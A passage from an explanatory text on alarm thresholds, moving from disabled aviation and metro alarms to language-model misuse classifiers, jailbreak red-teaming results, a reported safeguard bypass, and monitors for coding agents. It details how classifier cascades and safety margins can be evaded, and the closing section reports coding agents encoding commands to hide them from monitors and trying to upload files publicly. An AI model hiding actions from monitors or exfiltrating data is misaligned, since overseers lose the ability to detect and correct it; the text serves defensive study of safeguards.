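Managers can remove the protection for everyone with a single decision. This happened at the airport on the Pacific island of Guam, where a system was supposed to warn controllers if an aircraft flew too low. It produced so many nuisance alarms that staff restricted it to a ring one nautical mile wide, between 54 and 55 miles from the radar. It gave no warnings closer to the radar than that, where aircraft come in to land.

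The change was meant to last only until someone found a better solution. It took effect in February 1995, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). An inspection in July 1995 noted that the warnings were inhibited, but a new version of the software in 1996 kept the same setting.

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The low-altitude system raised no alarm. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Report* (2000) gives the probable cause as failures by the captain and crew during the approach. It lists the deliberate restriction of the warning system and the aviation authority's poor management of it as contributing factors.

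The authority restored the warnings 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce the nuisance alarms to about 18 a day. A tolerable compromise had evidently been possible, but nobody had made it a priority in the two and a half years when the nuisance alarms were the only visible problem. The authority then rechecked all 193 sites with the system. It found one where the settings did not match a new radar, and test flights at another showed that part of the area had no warnings, which nobody had known.

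Managers can also leave an alarm running but stop treating it as important. Before a fatal collision on the Washington Metro in June 2009, the train detection system was producing about 8,000 false track alarms a week, of which about 3,000 wrongly showed a track as vacant. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash* reports that managers gave the malfunctions low priority, so staff came to regard the alarms as a minor issue. The fault behind the collision also wrongly showed a track as vacant, and nobody corrected it for five days.

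IFATCA's paper shows that some employers of air traffic controllers still switch warnings off. At one European approach control unit, all the safety alerts are off. The conflict alert there had become a nuisance because technicians could not adjust it for the different distances that aircraft must keep. A South American provider silenced an alarm that sounded like a telephone and would have rung all day, though some of the provider's alerts still change colour on the screen. These are individual examples from 2023, and IFATCA does not estimate how common such decisions are.

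The federation proposed a rule that nobody may deactivate these alerts except for maintenance, changes or faults in the system. Some providers have found less drastic ways to reduce unwanted alerts. Several let staff suppress alerts for a single flight, such as an aircraft dropping parachutists. In two countries in the Americas, a controller can dismiss an early warning of a conflict. If the aircraft are still about to come too close, the alert returns and nobody can suppress it until they are safely apart.

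## How misuse classifiers for language models set their threshold

When a classifier that screens a chatbot's requests and answers raises an alarm, the system withholds the answer without waiting for anyone to respond, whereas the low-altitude warnings on Guam could help only if a controller heard them and spoke to the pilot. These classifiers are conservative detectors, so a pass doesn't prove that a request or answer is safe.

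### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system uses a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that define harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, harmful content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and harmless content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers to fit each rule. The researchers translate and reword these to produce more examples, then use them to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

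After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier gives a score that estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system irreversibly cuts the answer off as soon as a score exceeds the threshold, so one high score is enough to spoil a harmless answer. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, as with robot monitors that check every step of a run, and an average answer on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, had about 600 tokens. The researchers therefore trained the classifier partly on the highest score so far, since that score determines whether the answer is cut off. In a test with about 10,000 attempts to get round the safeguards, the classifier also stopped 1.17% of the answers too late, after they had revealed something harmful.

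Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the system could block at most 5% of single requests and raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, it could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 points.

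This method fixes how many false alarms users will face and accepts whatever number of misses results. Unlike the cost-minimising threshold, it doesn't require an estimate of the harm from a missed chemical weapons request. Because the number of false alarms is fixed, recognising harmless chemistry better also helps the classifiers catch attacks. Including examples from the harmless list improved their robustness by more than 40%, probably because harmless requests then scored lower, which allowed a lower threshold. A developer can also choose to accept more false alarms, as Anthropic later did for its model Claude Fable 5.

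### What users lose

A false alarm at Tencent took up 20 minutes of employees' time, whereas one from a misuse classifier leaves a user without an answer. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, the user gets an error message, and the filters "may sometimes inadvertently flag normal content".

If a classifier blocks 0.38% of harmless exchanges, users lose 3,800 answers in every million harmless exchanges. Having people review those alarms first, at ten minutes each, would take about 630 hours. Automatic blocking avoids that work, so low precision doesn't overwhelm reviewers. The false alarm rate matters more than precision because users with harmless questions care how often such questions get blocked. The drawback of automatic blocking is that no reviewer corrects a mistake before the user sees it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it offered a partial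 remedy by letting users continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model that posed less risk, CyberScoop reported.

### From 44% to 0.38%

The first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its designers had prioritized robustness because they were about to pay outsiders to attack it. They later trained new classifiers on the same rules with more data, a longer list of harmless topics and recalibrated thresholds. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74%, and the new system also blocked more attacks in a sample of those people had tried on the prototype. That comparison is biased toward the new system, since the attackers had targeted the old one. Still, most of the prototype's refusals evidently happened because its classifiers could not tell harmless requests from harmful ones well enough, not because catching attacks required them.

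Another version covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Some of the fall in added refusals from 1.74% may reflect the narrower rules.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show there was no increase. If the classifiers blocked 19 answers that the model would otherwise have given, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

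The average also understates the false alarm rate for people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the overall increase in refusals. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the false alarm rate was 26.05%, compared with 1.50% on the easier MMLU test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions while catching the same share of attacks, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

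### The two-stage cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the successor, which Anthropic presented in January 2026. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which examines each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the classifier needed 50% more computation. The researchers therefore ran a computationally intensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic.

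An *activation probe* selects that part. For each token a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

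The cascade works as follows:

1. The probe updates its score after every token and averages it with recent scores, so that a single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm.
2. If the average never exceeds a first threshold, the user gets the whole answer and no other classifier runs. This happens in about 94.5% of exchanges.
3. In the other 5.5%, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.
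4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and refuses if the total exceeds a second threshold.

The scores are log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated probability of harm. If the probe estimates 90% and the classifier estimates 1%, the scores are 2.20 and −4.60. Their weighted total is −0.86, which corresponds to 30%. This is below a second threshold of 50%, so the user gets the answer. If the classifier had estimated 50%, the combined estimate would have been 77% and the system would have refused. The second stage still uses the probe's score because the probe's errors overlap less with the classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers do with each other.

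Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates 55,000 and the system refuses 500. The second stage therefore clears 54,500, or 99% of those the probe flagged. If every flag from the probe led to a refusal, the system would refuse 110 times as many exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it escalates requests instead of refusing them. Each false alarm uses some computation, but the second classifier examines only 5.5% of traffic, so it does about one-eighteenth of the work it would do if it examined everything. The whole system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, so the rest of the saving probably comes from a second-stage classifier that uses less computation per exchange.

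A miss at the first stage is much more serious, because the second classifier never examines the exchange. Suppose the probe escalates 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 98% of those. The system then stops about 93 and misses seven. Even a perfect second stage could stop only 95. The probe can still escalate an exchange at any later token, but once the answer is complete, the user has it.

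The first threshold therefore needs to be low. In the intrusion detection example, requiring alarms from two detectors was the most expensive policy because it missed so many attacks. The cascade also requires two alarms, but the first comes from a probe whose threshold is low enough that it should miss few attacks. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, a similar probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed with a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A threshold that flags 5.5% of traffic should miss fewer, at least among attacks like those recorded.

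### What the refusal rate measures

The figure of 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged for refusal during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is right only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless. With a base rate π, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*,

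refusal rate = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*

The production system's refusal rate of 0.05% is a ceiling on its false alarm rate, because some refusals may be correct. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of the harmful ones, correct refusals account for 0.009 percentage points and the false alarm rate is 0.041%. If one in 2,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, every refusal would be correct. When the prototype refused 44% of traffic, the difference between the two rates hardly mattered, because nearly all the refused exchanges must have been harmless. At 0.05%, someone would have to examine a sample of the refusals to estimate the false alarm rate. Misses are even harder to measure from production traffic, since nobody has labelled the exchanges that passed.

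Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different models, rules and periods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also gives results for Anthropic's implementation of the older design, which allow a fairer comparison.

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
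|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate classifiers) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate falls by about a third from the first row to the last, though the final system refuses more than the two in between. Most of the drop from 0.38% seems to have come earlier. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it had already said, in the statement CyberScoop quoted, that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described them. The probe's clear advantage is that it needs less computation.

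### Red-team hours are not a proof

The third column of the table comes from *red teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. By the usual calculation, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, above the older design's measured rate. This test therefore can't establish that the final system is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

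Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field, and nobody had found one in the prototype either, after more than 3,000 hours. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by its classifiers. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

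If the participants spread their effort evenly, they worked about 2,600 hours before the first success, so a test that stopped at 1,736 hours would have found none. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants could see from an automatic grader when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But hours without a success don't limit the chance that somebody else will get past the classifiers.

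A fault outside the classifiers can also cause misses. During the prototype's test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. Because of this error, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced a similar choice in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests about ordinary security work and programming. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a request. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

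These weights apply to rates, so a single false alarm doesn't count ten times as much as a single miss. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. In an earlier version, misses had a weight of 1, so a miss would count as much as only 200 false alarms. The table compares the two weightings for the type of probe the researchers selected, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a prompted classifier.

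| | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless requests | 1.23% | 0.37% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
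| Attacks disguised by another model | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

Suppose a million short requests include 100 attacks. Raising the weight on misses from the lower to the higher setting increases the number of attacks the probe catches from 83 to 91, and the number of false alarms from about 2,100 to about 7,000. If every alarm leads to a refusal, users lose about 600 answers for each additional attack caught. That is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but not if it is only as bad as 200.

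A threshold chosen on short requests can fail badly on long ones, which in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its score over the whole request missed 99% of the long attacks, because a short harmful passage barely affects the average. A probe that sums the highest scores from any token missed none, but it raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless requests because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. The selected probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which kept both error rates low.

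Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with a different rule from Anthropic's. It passes requests with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide. The upper threshold has to be strict because a harmless request that scores above it is blocked without Flash checking it. As in Anthropic's cascade, an attack with a low probe score passes without a further check.

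The work informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini, but the paper reports rates only for test datasets, not live traffic, so its 0.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. The ordinary short requests in the test were also all about programming, where a cyberattack detector is most likely to raise false alarms, while most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with weapons.

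## The wide safety margin on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that protect important software. Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra classifiers around it, was available to everyone. When Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, they set strict limits on false alarms. For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to release the model sooner.

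The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that these *fallbacks* occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average.

A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier system refused. The figure also includes correct alarms and averages over people with very different questions. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and nearly all of those fell back, the average could stay below 5% even though biologists could hardly use the new model.

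### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers miss some harmful requests and that attackers try to make harmful requests seem innocent. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to let through only requests that look very clearly safe. This blocks some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, a range it calls the *safety margin*. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any earlier launch.

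Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests above 50 are doubtful or worse. An attacker finds a trick that lowers any score by 25. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, a harmful request that scored 70 now scores 45 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 20, that request is still blocked. A request that scored 40 would get through, but it was probably harmless. The lower threshold also means that every ordinary request between 20 and 50 triggers a fallback. The margin is not a guarantee, since a trick that lowered scores by 60 would still get the harmful request through.

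In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish. *Dual-use* work can help both attackers and defenders. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
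| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a "large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin still catches some |

Anthropic says security professionals routinely do the high-risk work. A penetration tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, and their requests to the model can look exactly like a criminal's. A classifier cannot reliably infer from the text who is asking or who has authorised the work, which is what distinguishes the two.

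Blocking the tester is a false alarm if the property is that Fable never helps a criminal, but not under every definition of the property. The same is true of the security analysts' benign triggers. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that kind of request, so its figures leave out much of what legitimate defenders lose.

### Why almost all biology was off limits

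Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

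Separating good from bad uses is also hard in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

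The refined classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, so the estimate of the delay seems fair. Waiting for it would have kept the model from everyone else for those eight weeks, although the model was unavailable for nearly three of them anyway for another reason. Biologists would have had to use an older model in either case, so compared with a delay, the broad block did them little harm beyond the annoyance of being blocked. This defence justifies a crude classifier while a better one is being built, but it does much less to justify still handing some research topics to a weaker model months later.

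### What a fallback costs

A fallback does less harm than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, so the operator can accept more false alarms. If a fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, and a miss is far worse than either, the flagging threshold that minimises expected harm falls to about a tenth of what it would be with refusals. The operator can then justify flagging requests that are much less suspicious.

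The argument works only if the weaker model cannot do the same harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the classifiers fired consistently during tests of hacking ability. Fable's results on those tests were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus does.

One false alarm can affect more than one answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the flagged text stays in the conversation, so sending it to Fable again triggers another block. Later turns therefore go straight to Opus. If several agents are working together, only the flagged one changes model. Two models of different ability could therefore each complete part of a researcher's long job.

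Companies that build Fable into their own software also have to request the fallback in every call. If they leave it out in one place, such as a retry button, a false alarm there produces a refusal. Anthropic reduced the financial cost by not charging for the input when a classifier blocks a request before any output appears, and by charging a tenth of the normal price for the input to Opus.

The safeguards also made Fable hard to evaluate. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, which implies that it refused roughly four questions in ten. These are exam questions, so hardly any of the people asking them would be planning an attack. The overall score across subjects fell only to 74.92%, because most topics rarely set off the classifiers.

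Allowing fallbacks distorts scores in a different way. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus took over. The combined result was 22.0%, which implies that Opus handled about 15% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

The article argues that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's abilities directly. This is a loss for anyone who wants to know what the model can do, but customers may care more about the combined score of the model and its safeguards, since that is the service they pay for. Anthropic can measure the safeguards' effect because Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. The safeguards probably account for most of the five-point gap, though some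 of it may be chance.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another set of safeguards, aimed at people building advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 attributes these to concern about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar protection. The targets included AI chip design and the systems for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

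These safeguards originally worked in secret. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the first version of the system card, in which Anthropic said Fable would keep answering but with limited effectiveness. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

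The policy drew immediate criticism. The software developer Willison (2026) called attention to it on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic is entitled to use visible filters and is consistent in doing so, even if they are frustrating. It objects to the hidden filters, which it calls the damaging part.

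The next day, Anthropic said that requests about AI development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for having made the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, and Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether, which it did not do.

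Anthropic is right that hiding a classifier's blocks can reduce false alarms. An attacker who sees each block can reword a request until it passes, so a classifier with visible blocks needs a wide safety margin. If the blocks are hidden, the attacker has much less to learn from, and a narrower margin may be enough.

But hiding the safeguard makes each false alarm worse. Someone who gets a fallback notice can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, while someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. Anthropic would also receive no complaints to help it find its mistakes. And because nobody could tell who was affected, every AI researcher who got a disappointing answer had reason to wonder whether it had been weakened, which spread the harm well beyond 0.03% of traffic. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version probably flags more harmless requests than the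 hidden one did, but Anthropic gave no new estimate in its statement.

### The bypass and the July classifier

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier.

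The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only on requests within the safety margin, which are blocked out of caution.

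The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifier misses others.

By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier was a poor trade in terms of direct harm, because it gave programmers more false alarms to stop Fable from doing something that several other models would do for anyone who asked. It may still have been worth adding because it was part of Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, and nobody would have had Fable at all unless those concerns were resolved. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

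The episode also showed a drawback of a wide margin. People will sometimes get past a block on harmless requests, and outsiders may treat this as a serious failure. Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each bypass from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. For example, getting a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability from 2021, would have been serious before anyone knew about it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

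### Fewer fallbacks from August to November

Anthropic reported large reductions in each of the next three updates, but the figures do not all count the same thing.

| Update | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology safeguards, August | About 85% | Biology fallbacks across its products, in its own testing | Fable 5 before the update |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | Earlier safeguards on Fable 5 |
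| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% | All blocks in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork | Fable 5.1 |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now help far more often with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

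Anthropic later described the 85% differently, as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is correct, the improvement for all biology requests was probably smaller. Either way, the improvement mainly helped patients, students and doctors.

Anthropic also states the September figure in two ways on the same page. It first says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and later that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The two are equivalent only if false and correct interventions fell by the same proportion. The second version is more precise, since a company can count interventions without deciding which were mistaken.

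Part of the September reduction came from a change in the rules. The new rules let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not write exploits. It still isn't allowed to search compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Suppose 40 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing that work would remove all 40, and the classifier would only have to cut the other 60 to 40 to reach a total reduction of 60%. The real proportions may be quite different, but changing what counts as a violation can greatly reduce interventions without making the classifier better at telling requests apart.

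The new rule also seems to permit much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do in June. The July classifier had therefore raised extra false alarms for two months partly to prevent something Anthropic then decided to allow.

There is better evidence that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of security-related sessions with older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

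Anthropic then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The 55% fall in total blocks implies that about three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity, if the other categories were negligible.

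If the successive reductions were comparable, cybersecurity blocks would now be at 16% of their earlier level and biology blocks at 9%. But the September figure covers only Claude Code, and its baseline may include the extra false alarms that the July classifier added. Users may also have changed their habits. A biologist who has learned that Fable hands over every question may start with another model, which lowers the number of fallbacks even if the classifier has not improved.

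### Exemptions for verified users

A better classifier cannot solve the penetration tester's problem, because the missing information is about the person. Anthropic instead vets people and organisations and loosens the safeguards for those it approves. It runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government.

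In September, the cybersecurity programme offered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos was to be added later. The life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes, and organisations could apply for access to Mythos through either one.

Vetting should make violations rarer among approved users than among the public. If so, almost every alarm about their work would be false, which is a good reason to raise fewer of them. But the scheme shifts part of the burden from the classifier to the applicant. An independent researcher, or a small company outside the United States, may do the same legitimate work as an approved laboratory and find it harder to qualify. Approved accounts also become more attractive to steal.

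Anthropic also gives defenders access to Mythos by restricting the task instead of verifying the user. Claude Security, which uses Mythos, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining the verification programme. Because the product does only a narrow, mostly defensive job, Anthropic needs to know less about the person using it.

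### Whether misses rose

A looser threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more misuse through. The reductions are therefore progress only if the classifiers still catch as much misuse as before, and there is much less evidence on that than on false alarms.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier in the August biology update would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure in the announcement. Pogorelec reports that, according to the company, the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before.

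The fullest evidence concerns cybersecurity on Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested the classifiers on a fixed set of harmful examples and reports that they "fully saturate" it, meaning they flagged essentially everything. This rules out a large increase in misses on similar requests. But a nearly perfect score can't show whether the classifiers are slightly worse than their predecessors, or how they handle attacks outside the set.

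A test against an active attacker is more informative. Anthropic gave a language model playing the attacker up to 400 calls to complete a harmful task. The attacker saw when it was blocked and could go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

Outside testers found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work. Of the other ten, six produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with help from a less capable model. Anthropic says that in all ten, Fable answered only requests that its policy allows, so even a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have let them through. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two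 of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of about 3% on similar harmful questions.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that Fable 5.1's lower intervention rate comes from letting many more cyberattacks through. Neither the tests nor Anthropic's announcements of the June, August and September changes give a miss rate for real use. The public evidence for the biology update is even weaker, although biology is the field where Anthropic feared a catastrophe.

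Measuring misses in real traffic would be difficult. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifiers miss 5% of those, reviewers would have to read about two million exchanges to find one miss. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. It could run a slower, more accurate classifier on a sample of the exchanges that had passed and have people check only what it flagged. This would give a minimum figure for misses. Publishing that figure before and after each update would show whether the smaller margin had let more misuse through.

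## Monitoring of AI agents and the load on human reviewers

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in one job, and any of them could delete files or send private data to a stranger. A classifier that screens the user's request covers little of this activity. AI companies therefore have a second language model, the monitor, read the agent's *trajectory*, the record of its inputs and actions. The record often includes the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The monitor's instructions describe the behaviour to look for, such as getting round a restriction. The monitor rates the severity of any match, and people examine the more serious cases.

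### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time, and it covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic. People were to review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Over about five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. It caught agents encoding commands to hide them from monitors, for example, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

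If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on about 0.001% to 0.005% of trajectories. Nearly all trajectories are presumably safe, so the false alarm rate for moderate alerts can't be much higher than that. The invented monitor in the example with ten million transcripts had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, at least 20 times as high.

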